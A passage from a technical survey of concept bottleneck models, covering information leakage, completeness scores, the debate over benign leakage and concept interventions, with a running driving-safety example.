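The subtraction allows for concepts that tend to occur together, such as pedestrians and zebra crossings. The formula divides by the concepts' entropies, so it only works for concepts that vary. Suppose pedestrians and red lights each appear in half of all images, independently of each other. The "red light" score is 0.9 when the light is red and 0.1 otherwise. When someone is there, the "pedestrian" score is 0.9 if the light is red and 0.8 if it isn't. When nobody is there, it is 0.2 if the light is red and 0.1 if it isn't. Rounding gives the right answer for both concepts. But the "pedestrian" score has four equally likely values, so its entropy is two bits, and one of those bits is whether the light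 is red. Leakage is 1/√(2 × 1) − 0 = 0.71.

### How researchers found the problem

Margeloiu and colleagues questioned concept bottleneck models within a year of their introduction, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They used methods that highlight the pixels behind a prediction and found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. They recommended using hard concepts and training the two stages independently.

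In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) gave a network two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and tested whether it could tell if other handwritten digits were odd or even. Both concepts are false for every one of those digits, so their true values are useless for the task, but a label predictor given the concept scores still did better than chance. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the same researchers showed hard (binary) concepts can also leak extra information, though less.

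*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi et al., 2022) connects leakage to the design's assumption that the concepts contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. When this assumption is false, training for accuracy encourages the network to encode the missing information in the concept scores. The paper's remedy passes on only bits. It predicts the concepts one after another, so each prediction can use the earlier ones, and adds unnamed bits, called a side channel, for relevant information that the named concepts lack. A proof can treat the side-channel bits as unknown, like the rule selection in the memory reasoner.

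### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues trained many models under controlled conditions to find the causes of leakage. In one comparison, on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, two soft models predicted every concept and label correctly. They differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts, and the model with a tenth of the other's weight leaked clearly more.

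Raising that weight reduces leakage in soft models, but it never eliminated leakage for any kind of model in these experiments. At very high weights, some models learned the task badly or began to leak more again. Raw scores, which can take any value, leaked more than probabilities, even at the best weight. An incomplete list of concepts also increased leakage.

A label predictor that was too simple also increased leakage. When the researchers paired a linear predictor with a task that no linear function of the concepts could solve, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, because the encoder had distorted the concepts to make up for the predictor. The same problem should arise when a person fixes a formula and trains the encoder through it, if the training labels contain exceptions that the formula lacks, such as the right turns on red.

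Concept embedding models, which pass on a whole vector for each concept, are the worst case. Training supervises only the probability attached to each concept, so the vectors can also hold any other information that helps predict the final answer. Final-answer accuracy rose and fell with the amount of label information in the vectors and had no clear relation to concept accuracy. Stronger concept supervision made the problem worse in one respect, because each vector then held more information about other concepts.

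### Other ways to measure it

Parisini and colleagues' label score examines one concept at a time, so it can miss information that only a combination reveals. Suppose the "pedestrian" and "red light" scores each vary slightly, and the driver turned exactly when both were a little high or both a little low. Either score alone would tell nothing about the turn. Makonnen and colleagues therefore measure all the concepts together, as

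I(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

This is how much knowing the scores reduces uncertainty about the label when the true concepts are already known. To estimate it, they train two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and one from the true concepts and the scores, then compare the probabilities the classifiers assign to the correct labels.

The estimate's accuracy depends on these classifiers. Makonnen and colleagues tested three types on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information the scores contained. When they reduced that information, the estimates mostly fell, as they should. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, tracked the changes most reliably. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although leakage cannot be negative. An auditor with a weak classifier could also miss extra information that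 a stronger label predictor uses.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a test for leakage that is easier to picture. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. One simple classifier predicts the label from the true values of the weakest concept, then of the two weakest, and so on. Another does the same with the concept scores. If the scores of nearly irrelevant concepts predict the label much better than the true values do, the scores must contain extra information. The leakage score is the average advantage of the scores over the true values, scaled so that its maximum is 1.

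Ordinary concept bottleneck models, trained on human labels, scored 0.18 on pictures of simple shapes, 0.41 on celebrity photographs and 0.10 on birds. They detected concepts almost perfectly on the shapes. On the photographs, where the task was to predict the celebrity's gender, "big lips" and "bald" appeared to leak the most.

Debole and colleagues were mainly interested in models that get their concept labels from a vision-language model instead of from people, which is far cheaper. These models had leakage scores between 0.42 and 0.99 on the celebrity photographs, but only 0.01 or 0.02 on the birds. A bird's true attributes almost determine its species, so a concept score can hardly be more informative about the species than they are. Most of the models still detected the bird concepts poorly, and one named the species about as well as the ordinary model, so a low leakage score is not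 evidence that a concept is good.

### The missing half of the training objective

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows directly from the training objective. The concept penalty requires each unit in the bottleneck to be sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to predict its concept, but not minimal, meaning that it contains only that information. A unit that encoded the entire image would satisfy the penalty perfectly, as long as the concept could still be read from it.

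Their remedy adds the missing requirement to training. For a concept that is either present or absent, training sets a target of +3 when it is present and −3 when it is absent, and penalises the squared distance between the unit's value and the target. A weight γ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty pulls the unit towards the same value for every image with a red light, whatever the driver did next. Training also adds random noise to each unit, which blurs the small differences that remain.

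To test the result, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images out of the concept list and measured how much the network's internal values revealed about them beyond what the concepts did. The table shows this extra information as a percentage of the total uncertainty about each withheld property, averaged over the properties relevant to the task. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain artificial scenes, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. "Minimal" is the new model at its strictest setting.

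| Dataset | Extra information, ordinary network | Extra information, bottleneck | Extra information, minimal | Task accuracy, bottleneck | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

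The bottleneck kept out surprisingly little information beyond the concepts. On the bird images, it retained as much of this information as a network without concepts. It also retained properties useless for the task, such as the orientation of the scene in Shapes3D.

The remedy worked completely on the artificial scenes of Shapes3D and only slightly on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the artificial scenes fell, as it should have. The task in Shapes3D is to name one of four shapes, and the listed concepts contain almost no information about shape, so a model whose scores carry only those concepts should do little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The ordinary bottleneck model reached 100% because its scores also carried information about the shape.

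At the weakest setting of γ, the measured extra information on Shapes3D fell to 2.5%, but the model still classified every shape correctly. The measurement covered floor and wall colours but not shape, which was evidently still leaking. Someone who audits a driving model for leaked information about the weather could similarly miss a leak about permitted turns.

Almudévar and colleagues also examined models with hard concepts, which round their internal values before passing them to the label predictor. Before rounding, these values contained about as much extra information as those of the ordinary bottleneck model. The label predictor never receives this extra information, but it is still present in the activations if someone reads or steers them before rounding.

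### CBM-Bench

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) make the most complete comparison so far. They point out that researchers still judge most new models only by concept and task accuracy, and they apply a common set of further tests to six variants. Three use hard concepts: Havasi and colleagues' model, which predicts concepts one after another, and two versions of a stochastic model that learns how concepts vary together. The other three use soft concepts: the ordinary bottleneck model, the concept embedding model and the minimal model of Almudévar and colleagues.

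The variants all use the same kind of image network, trained three times on each of three datasets. The first is the familiar bird dataset. The second, PartImageNet, has 40 parts, such as "car side mirror" and "fish fin", for 158 classes of animals and objects. The third, Pascal-Part, has 89 parts for 20 classes, and the researchers kept only its pictures that show a single object.

Every model except the minimal model detected concepts with at least 95% accuracy. The minimal model reached 72% on the birds and 77% on Pascal-Part. Almudévar and colleagues had reported about 96% for the same method on the birds, so the method's results seem to depend heavily on how it is trained.

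Alshami and colleagues measure leakage with Parisini and colleagues' concept-to-label score. The hard variants leaked almost nothing on any dataset. The soft variants leaked more, especially on the two datasets of parts, where the concepts identify the class less well. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage on PartImageNet but made little difference on the bird dataset.

#### Purity

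A purity score measures whether each true concept has one predicted concept that matches it much better than any other does. The distance between a true concept *c* and a predicted concept *ĉ* is H(*c* | *ĉ*) + H(*ĉ* | *c*), the uncertainty about each that remains when the other is known. The agreement between them is 1 / (1 + distance). Purity is the agreement of the best match minus that of the second best, averaged over all true concepts. The hard variants scored higher than the soft ones on every dataset.

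Comparisons between datasets are harder to interpret, because the highest possible purity depends on how common the concepts are. A perfect detector for a concept present in half of all images has an agreement of 1. If its nearest rival is an unrelated concept that is equally common, the rival's agreement is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, so purity is 0.67. If both concepts are present in only 2% of images, there is little uncertainty about either, so the rival's agreement rises to 0.78 and purity can't exceed 0.22. Purity is also limited when concepts occur together. Almost every PartImageNet picture with a snake's head also has its body, so even a flawless model would have two predicted concepts that match "snake head" well. This may explain part of the lower purity on the two sets of parts, which Alshami and colleagues also attribute to the datasets.

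#### Localisation

Alshami and colleagues check whether a concept's evidence comes from the right part of the image by using attribution methods, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. The localisation score is the share of positive contributions that falls inside the region people marked for the concept. With Grad-CAM, the method they use for their main results, they summarise the scores as about 40% on the birds for the hard variants, 16% on PartImageNet and 5% on Pascal-Part. The table shows the range of the models' averages under three attribution methods.

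| Dataset | Average size of a part, as a share of the picture | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | – | 26–40% | 53–68% | 22–29% |
| PartImageNet | 7% | 11–17% | 20–23% | 11–12% |
| Pascal-Part | 5% | 6–7% | 8–10% | 5–6% |

The column of part sizes, averaged from the benchmark's own statistics, shows what a map would score if its evidence were spread evenly over the whole picture. On Pascal-Part this baseline is about 5%, and the models score barely above it under two of the three methods.

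However, the maps may account for some of this weakness. Grad-CAM usually works on a coarse grid, 7 × 7 cells for this kind of network. One cell covers 2% of the picture, while an eye in Pascal-Part covers about 0.3%, so no model could score well on eyes. The methods also disagree about which model is best. On the birds, the ranking by Input × Gradient was practically unrelated to the ranking by either of the other methods. The scores support the conclusion that localisation is poor on small parts, but they don't justify choosing one variant over another.

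A related test measures how similar the regions highlighted for the same concept are across different pictures. A second network converts each region into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, and the score is the average similarity between these lists. The averages ranged from 34% to 52%. This test needs no marked regions, but a model could score well even if the region highlighted for "tail" was always the whole animal.

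#### Substituted attributes

For the most direct test, Alshami and colleagues use SUB, an earlier benchmark of generated bird images in which one attribute has been replaced by another, so a species that normally has black wings might have red ones. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of images, which Alshami and colleagues describe as worse than chance, and correctly stopped reporting the old one in 50–61%. Generated images may differ from photographs in other ways that confuse a network, but the models seem to recognise the species and report the attributes that go with it, which is the explanation Alshami and colleagues favour.

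The dataset assigns attributes to whole species, which makes it easy for a network to predict a concept without seeing it. Every member of a species with a red wing has the label "red wing", even when a branch hides the wing. A network that identified the species and looked up its attributes would have perfect concept accuracy on ordinary photographs and no measured leakage, because its outputs would equal the labels exactly. Only a test that examines or changes the visual evidence for a concept can expose such a network.

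Faults in the labels affect any measure that compares scores with them. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the bird dataset, whose concept labels it describes as noisy, sometimes missing and partly subjective. If an annotator mislabels a concept that the network got right, the mismatch can look like leakage. Leakage can also go undetected if the network has learned the annotators' habits.

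#### Spread of the evidence, and concepts without labels

Alshami and colleagues also delete concepts one at a time, starting with the most useful, and record how quickly the final answers get worse. On the birds, accuracy averaged over the whole sequence of deletions was 7–9% for the hard variants and 47% for the concept embedding model. The embedding model's vectors evidently repeat the same information many times, so removing the vector for "red wing" does not remove the model's information about red wings. The test replaces each deleted value with zero, which may never have occurred as an input in training, and this may cause part of any drop in accuracy.

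Concepts that a network discovers by itself, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, have no true values to compare with, so these formulas cannot measure their leakage. The benchmark instead takes the 15 pictures that activate a feature most strongly and checks whether the highlighted regions fall into separate visual groups. On a large collection of everyday photographs, the regions formed separate groups for between 33% and 65% of features, depending on the model. A feature that responds to both traffic lights and tail lights would be a poor variable for a rule about either. The score agreed moderately with the judgements of 45 people (a correlation of 0.51).

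### What hard concepts give a rule-writer

Hard concepts are either 0 or 1, and the label predictor receives the same values that the proof uses, so the checker has covered every combination that can arise on the road. The predictor that went at 0.6 and stopped at 0.9 has to treat both scores alike, because it now receives the same value for each. GAVEL's basic rules also use only 0 or 1, so they have the same advantage.

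Parisini and colleagues hold that hard models have no leakage by definition, while Makonnen and colleagues accept Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that they have some. They disagree partly because Parisini and colleagues' definition of a hard model includes independent training. Rounding the scores does not by itself guarantee zero leakage. If the encoder in the driving example scored red lights at 0.4 when the driver turned and 0.9 when the driver waited, the scores would round to 0 and 1, and leakage would still be 1.

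A hard concept can leak only through its errors, because a correct bit is identical to the true value. This makes leakage much easier to limit. A concept that is wrong 4% of the time can reveal at most 0.24 bits beyond its true value. The hard models in CBM-Bench were wrong on about 4% of the bird attributes, so 112 such attributes could together reveal up to 27 bits. Fewer than eight bits are enough to identify one of 200 species. The real figure is probably far lower than 27, but a near-zero average per concept does not prove that the whole list is free of leakage.

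With independent training, the label predictor can't learn to exploit these errors, because its training data doesn't show which mistakes the encoder tends to make on each class. A handwritten formula has the same protection, as long as nobody trains the encoder through it.

When the concepts are insufficient for the task, rounding makes the model lose the accuracy it gained from leakage. Rounding also discards the difference between an uncertain score of 0.51 and a confident 0.99, which a cautious gate might use.

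Most importantly, rounding does not change what evidence the network uses to compute a value. Suppose a network has learned to output 1 for "red light" whenever the cars ahead are standing still. If the cars always stop on red, it outputs 1 at red lights in ordinary traffic, and neither formula detects leakage. Every proof about the label predictor also remains valid. But at a red light at an empty junction at night, the network outputs 0 and the car drives through.

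## Do the concepts cover everything that matters?

A rule can exclude a hazard only if it has a variable for that hazard, so the list of concepts may be too short even when every concept is accurate and free of leakage. Researchers usually measure whether the concepts are enough to predict what a particular network does or the right answer to its task, but a safety rule needs concepts that cover the hazards it is meant to exclude.

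Suppose a driving network has never learned to detect cyclists. The concepts "pedestrian" and "red light" may then predict everything the network does, but they don't cover the task, because the human drivers in its training recordings also stopped for cyclists. With "cyclist" added, the concepts may predict every decision those drivers made. But if no recording shows a fallen tree, a rule-writer still can't use these concepts to forbid driving into one.

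A list of concepts can also cover the hazards and little else. A rule against running red lights needs only the concept "red light". That concept can't predict when the network changes lanes or slows for a bend, but a gate can enforce the rule without predicting either.

### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a score for how well a list of concepts accounts for a network's predictions. They treat each concept as a direction in the activations of one layer, and score an input by how closely its activations align with that direction. A small added network tries to rebuild the layer's activations from these concept scores alone. The rest of the original network then turns the rebuilt activations into a prediction. The completeness score is

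η = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance)

where the accuracy from the concepts is the best that any such rebuilding can achieve. If guessing is right 10% of the time, the original network 90% and the concepts 70%, the score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. The concepts preserve three quarters of the network's advantage over guessing.

To measure how well the concepts cover the task instead, Yeh and colleagues replace the network's predictions with the true labels, which are right 100% of the time. If 70% is also the best accuracy any predictor can reach with these concepts, the score falls to 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67.

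Both versions count correct answers, so even a score of 1 doesn't mean the concepts reproduce the network's behaviour. If the network is wrong on 10% of images and the concept-based prediction is wrong on a different 10%, the score is 1 although the two disagree on 20% of images.

The score applies to a list as a whole, and removing a single concept can lower it from 1 to 0. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, each of *m* concepts is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and the network outputs their XOR, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The full list has a score of 1. If any one concept is missing, the rest give no information about the output, so the score is 0. A staircase light with a switch at each end works the same way, since the position of one switch doesn't show whether the light is on.

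Rare hazards cause the opposite problem, because leaving out a vital concept may hardly change the score. Suppose a stop-or-go network is right 95% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time. Predictions made from the concepts alone are just as accurate, except that they are wrong on every image of a fallen tree, which is one image in 10,000. The concepts' completeness score is (0.9499 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 0.9998.

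*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) suggests labelling more concepts when the score is too low. That is sensible, but a high score is no reason to stop looking for missing hazards. Dividing the score among the concepts, as a method called ConceptSHAP does, does not help much either. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) tested ConceptSHAP on restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the food. ConceptSHAP predicted the effect of each change on a model's rating less well than a baseline that looked up another review with the desired aspects.

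### What good reconstruction guarantees

For concepts that a network discovers by itself, as in a sparse autoencoder, nobody has to estimate completeness from scratch. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that good reconstruction implies it. An encoder turns a layer's activations into concept values, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from those values. The theorem relates three errors, each a root mean square over a chosen distribution of inputs:

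- The reconstruction error is the distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the network's original outputs and its outputs when it continues from the rebuilt activations.
- The incompleteness is the smallest output error that any function of the concept values could achieve.

The result is

incompleteness ≤ fidelity error ≤ *L* × reconstruction error

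where *L* limits how much the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activations. The theorem assumes that a finite *L* exists, which is true of many common network layers. The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by the rest of the network is itself a function of the concept values, so the best such function can't do worse. The second follows from the definition of *L*. With *L* = 3 and a reconstruction error of 0.2, for example, some function of the concept values reproduces the network's outputs with an error of at most 0.6.

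In tests on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the first bound was fairly tight. When Kůr and colleagues trained new predictors on the concept values, these reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. The second bound was loose. The fidelity error was about a quarter of that bound just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point in the network.

This guarantee applies to the average error, so errors on rare inputs can still be large. Suppose the reconstruction is perfect except on the one image in 10,000 that shows a fallen tree, where it is off by 10. The root-mean-square error is √(0.0001 × 10²) = 0.1, which looks excellent. If the test images include no fallen trees, the failure doesn't affect the figure.

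Even perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee concepts that a rule can use. An encoder that copies the activations unchanged reconstructs them perfectly, but its "concepts" are just the raw activations. Kůr and colleagues therefore leave the meaning of the concepts to a separate evaluation. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a sparse autoencoder can keep the information and still lack the concept. It may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. It may also learn a general feature that fails to activate in some cases because more specialised features cover them. For example, a "pedestrian" feature might not activate for people in wheelchairs because another feature does. The reconstruction would still be accurate, but a rule that used only the "pedestrian" feature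 would let the car drive on.

A larger autoencoder doesn't reliably solve this. When Klotz and colleagues matched features to human-labelled concepts, larger autoencoders gave better statistical matches. But their matched features tended to respond less reliably when the researchers changed a single attribute in an image. The researchers recommend a moderate-sized autoencoder.

### Why averages hide rare concepts

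Average coverage can look high even when many concepts are missing, as an example from medical vocabulary shows. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) tests software that suggests standard clinical terms for a patient's notes. The test notes contained 4,068 different terms, and 1,278 of these (31%) never appeared in the training notes. The missing terms were rare and made up only 9.7% of occurrences in the test, so a system limited to the training vocabulary could still cover 90% of occurrences. The software also did badly on rare terms that it had seen in training. The correct term was among its first ten suggestions 44% of the time if it had occurred in more than ten training notes, but only 8% if it had occurred in one or two.

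The hazards that matter most to a safety rule are often among these rare concepts, partly because people already work to prevent them. Whoever writes the rule therefore needs a list of hazards from outside the model and its data, such as from accident reports or a hazard analysis, and has to check that each hazard has a variable. The list will still omit hazards that nobody thought of. A broader concept such as "road clear" would cover unlisted obstacles, such as fallen trees or escaped cattle, but it is harder to label and test, and a detector trained on ordinary obstacles may not recognise an unusual one.

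### Forty concepts for 158 classes

PartImageNet, one of the datasets in CBM-Bench, shows how a large gap in a model's concepts can go unnoticed. It has only 40 part labels for 158 classes of animals and objects, so many classes share the same parts. When Alshami and colleagues trained a classifier on the true values of all 40 concepts, its accuracy was only about 12%. The table compares the accuracy of models with hard and soft concepts to that of an unrestricted network.

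| Dataset | Concepts per class | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.56 | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 0.25 | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 4 | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

On PartImageNet, the hard models come close to the label accuracy that the true concepts allow. The soft models exceed that limit by about 60 points, although both kinds detect the concepts with 98–99% accuracy. The soft models must therefore be using information that the true concept values don't contain. In the ordinary bottleneck model, the label predictor receives only the concept scores, so this information must leak through their exact values, which the hard models round away.

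With a chance level of 1 in 158, the true concept values would get a completeness score of about (0.12 − 0.006) / (0.77 − 0.006) = 0.15. The soft concept scores would get between 0.92 and 0.97, because leaked information counts as coverage in the formula. An auditor who wants to know whether the named concepts are enough should use their true values, or at least rounded scores.

Some of the gap between hard and soft models on Pascal-Part comes from how well the models trained rather than from missing concepts. Two hard models with the same concepts and the same 96% concept accuracy reached 52% and 70%. On PartImageNet, the classifier trained on true values shows that training quality can't explain most of the gap.

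### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a company building a classifier shouldn't have to accept 10% accuracy when 75% is available. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. Models built on automatically discovered concepts still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks. A model with an incomplete list must either give up accuracy or use information from outside the list, which is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga recommends allowing leakage, provided it is "benign".

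The definition divides the representation of each concept, Ĉᵢ, into a part C̄ᵢ that an operator overwrites when correcting the concept and a residual Rᵢ that stays as it was. *X* is the input, *Y* the label and *C* the true concepts, and the subscript −*i* means all concepts except *i*. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: I(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The residuals contain all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the true concepts.
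- Localisation: I(*Y*; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that the operator overwrites tells the label predictor as much about the label as the true concept would.

In the example of the city where cars may turn right at a red light, the model has no concept for a permitted turn. Sufficiency requires the residuals to record whether the driver was allowed to turn. Localisation requires the model to keep the useful information about the red light only in the part that an operator can overwrite.

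#### Training for benign leakage

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective: the error on the task after every concept has its true value. At that point the label predictor knows *C* and *R*, so the lowest error it can reach, measured as remaining uncertainty, is

H(*Y* | *C*, *R*) = H(*Y* | *C*) − I(*Y*; *R* | *C*)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can reduce the error further only by putting more of the missing information into the residuals, as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that overwriting a concept doesn't change the residuals and that the label predictor can represent the true probabilities.

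There is no such proof for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where training writes its true value is simpler than storing it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 units of an otherwise ordinary network with true concept values during training, but never rewarded the units for predicting those concepts. The units still learned to predict them, scoring an image with the concept above one without it 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

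#### Results on an incomplete list

The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of their 112 attributes. The leaky model has a unit for each of these attributes and 500 more units without labels, all of which feed into the label predictor. The experiment compares this model with an independently trained bottleneck model, which has little leakage.

| | Leaky model with the added loss | Independent model |
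|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Image with a concept scores above one without it | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The leaky model is far more accurate, with almost no harm to its concepts. It also responds well to corrections, and with several concepts corrected it did better than the independent model did with all 22 corrected. The same kind of leaky model trained without the added loss hardly improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concepts.

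Finally, to compare how the models use their concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in the label predictor for each species. The leaky model and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five on average. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a leaky model trained without the added loss shared only 2.01 with the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that if the independent model counts as interpretable, the leaky model trained with the added loss should too.

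The top five weights only weakly support such a broad conclusion, because they don't show how much the other 517 units contribute together. Those units presumably account for most of the 26-point difference in accuracy, so the named concepts would not have been enough to get the right answer on about a quarter of the photographs.

The advantage also depends on the model's design. Models that keep the leaked information when a concept is corrected gave similar results on four other sets of concepts and images. Ordinary soft models hold the leaked information in the concept's score, so correcting the score erases it. With only 9 of 85 animal attributes, these models started out more accurate than the independent model but became less accurate as Espinosa Zarlenga corrected their concepts.

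### Does the defence hold for safety rules?

Espinosa Zarlenga sorts the objections to leakage into claims about correcting concepts, about interpretability and about safety, and answers only the first two. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but attributes them to shortcut learning in neural networks generally and writes that "we will not aim to disprove their validity in this work". That limit is reasonable for a paper on accuracy and interpretability, but shortcut learning can still defeat a safety rule even if it is a problem for all neural networks.

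A rule can't refer to anything in the 500 unnamed units. A driving network of this design might use them to detect a fallen tree and brake, but no rule could require it to. If retraining removed the ability, the concept values would look the same as before. The unnamed units could also record that drivers on a certain street often turn on red, and lead the network to turn on red where it is forbidden.

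Leakage scores may not reveal such a route. Skirzyński and colleagues measured an average concept-to-label leakage of 0.05 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM got the better score because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

The defence does work when a concept serves as a trigger, because the gate applies its formula outside the network and blocks a forbidden action however the network arrived at it. In the bird experiment, the named concepts were almost as accurate in the leaky model as in the other one, so an operator could have the better classifier and still use the concepts in a gate. Language model operators have hardly any alternative to a leaky model, because the activations contain far more than any list of named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that researchers who study these models take this for granted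 and try to confine each concept to a known place. GAVEL's detectors work under the same conditions.

The defence fails when a concept serves as a premise in a proof, because the proof has to account for everything the label predictor receives. Suppose a red light subtracts 4 from the network's score for "go", and an unnamed unit has a weight of 2. If that unit takes the value 3, it adds 6 and outweighs the red light. The definition of benign leakage doesn't limit these values, so a checker that treats them as unknown will find a counterexample to almost any prohibition. Proofs can still be possible when the network uses extra information. The memory reasoner of Debot and colleagues uses the whole image, but only to choose among rules that the checker has already examined.

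When an operator wants to steer the model by changing a concept, the defence offers good average results but no guarantee. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that the two conditions don't make corrections safe. Correcting a wrong concept can increase the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

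Correcting a concept can do harm. Suppose half of all images show a red light, and the car should stop exactly when there is one. The network's reading should be 1 for a red light and 0 otherwise, but it is wrong in a random 5% of images, and a residual unit is 1 in exactly those images. The label predictor outputs "stop" when just one of the two values is 1, so it is always right. Both conditions hold exactly, because the true concept determines the label, and the reading and the residual together are as informative as the true concept. Now suppose the network misreads a red light as 0. The residual is 1, so the car is about to stop. If an operator notices the mistake and changes the 0 to a 1, both values are 1, and the car drives through the red light.

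Espinosa Zarlenga's added loss would discourage this arrangement, because the network fails once its only concept is correct. But the loss applies only when every concept has its true value, and an operator with a hundred concepts will usually correct two or three. Verghese and colleagues found that the loss reduced the harm from correcting everything but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some concepts. They therefore also penalize each individual correction that increases the error. Training with both terms made harmful partial corrections much rarer and less severe, and the models predicted concepts and labels as well as before.

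## Does changing a concept change what the network does?

A network can predict a concept correctly without using it to make decisions. Suppose one branch of a driving network predicts "pedestrian" for a dashboard display, while another chooses the action directly from the image. Even if the display is always right, the car would drive the same way without it. Measuring accuracy cannot distinguish this network from one that brakes because of the concept, but an intervention can. If overwriting "pedestrian" never changes the action, the network is not using the concept to drive.

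A rule that only blocks actions works even if the concept doesn't affect the network's action, because the gate applies the brakes itself. But an emergency stop can be dangerous on a motorway. When a second sensor detects a person the network missed, the gate may instead set "pedestrian" to 1 and let the network slow down or steer around them. This kind of repair works only if changing the concept changes the action in the right way.

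### Replacing predictions with true values

The standard experiment simulates an expert who corrects the model's concepts without mistakes. Researchers take test images with known concept values, replace the model's predictions for one group of related concepts (such as all the wing colours) with the true values, rerun the label predictor and measure the error. Then they correct a second group, a third and so on, and plot the error against the number of groups corrected. If the model uses its concepts properly, the error falls as more groups are corrected.

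Koh and colleagues corrected their ten x-ray concepts one at a time, in a fixed order chosen using separate images. Correcting two concepts reduced the root-mean-square error in arthritis grade, which ran from 0 to 3, from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected groups of concepts in random order, and only where the relevant body part was visible. Accuracy again improved substantially, but they had to correct several groups, probably because many of the random corrections were irrelevant to the bird.

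Choosing the right concepts to correct greatly reduces the number of corrections needed. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) had to correct 43 bird concepts to halve the error when they chose at random, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose predicted probabilities were closest to 0.5.

The bird results also overstate how well interventions usually work. In this dataset, all images of a species have the same concept labels, so the true values nearly identify the species, and correcting all of them reduced the error to zero. On SkinCon, a collection of skin-disease images annotated by experts, the error was still around 29% after all the concepts were corrected. Shin and colleagues reproduced the difference with artificial data. Correcting every concept removed all errors when the full list was available,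 but an error of about 13% remained when they hid half of the concepts.

### Why the training scheme matters

The label predictor usually responds best to an expert's corrections after independent training, because it has learned from true values like those the expert supplies. Under the other two schemes, it has learned from the encoder's predictions. If the encoder usually gives 0.7 for a real bone spur, the label predictor has learned to associate 0.7 with a spur and may never have received the 1 that an expert would enter.

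On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues' independent model started with a slightly higher error than the other two (0.435 against 0.418) but had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct. It also responded best to corrections on the birds. Part of its advantage there may come from the other models' use of raw scores, which required improvised replacement values. When Koh and colleagues gave the joint model's label predictor probabilities instead of raw scores, its species error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better.

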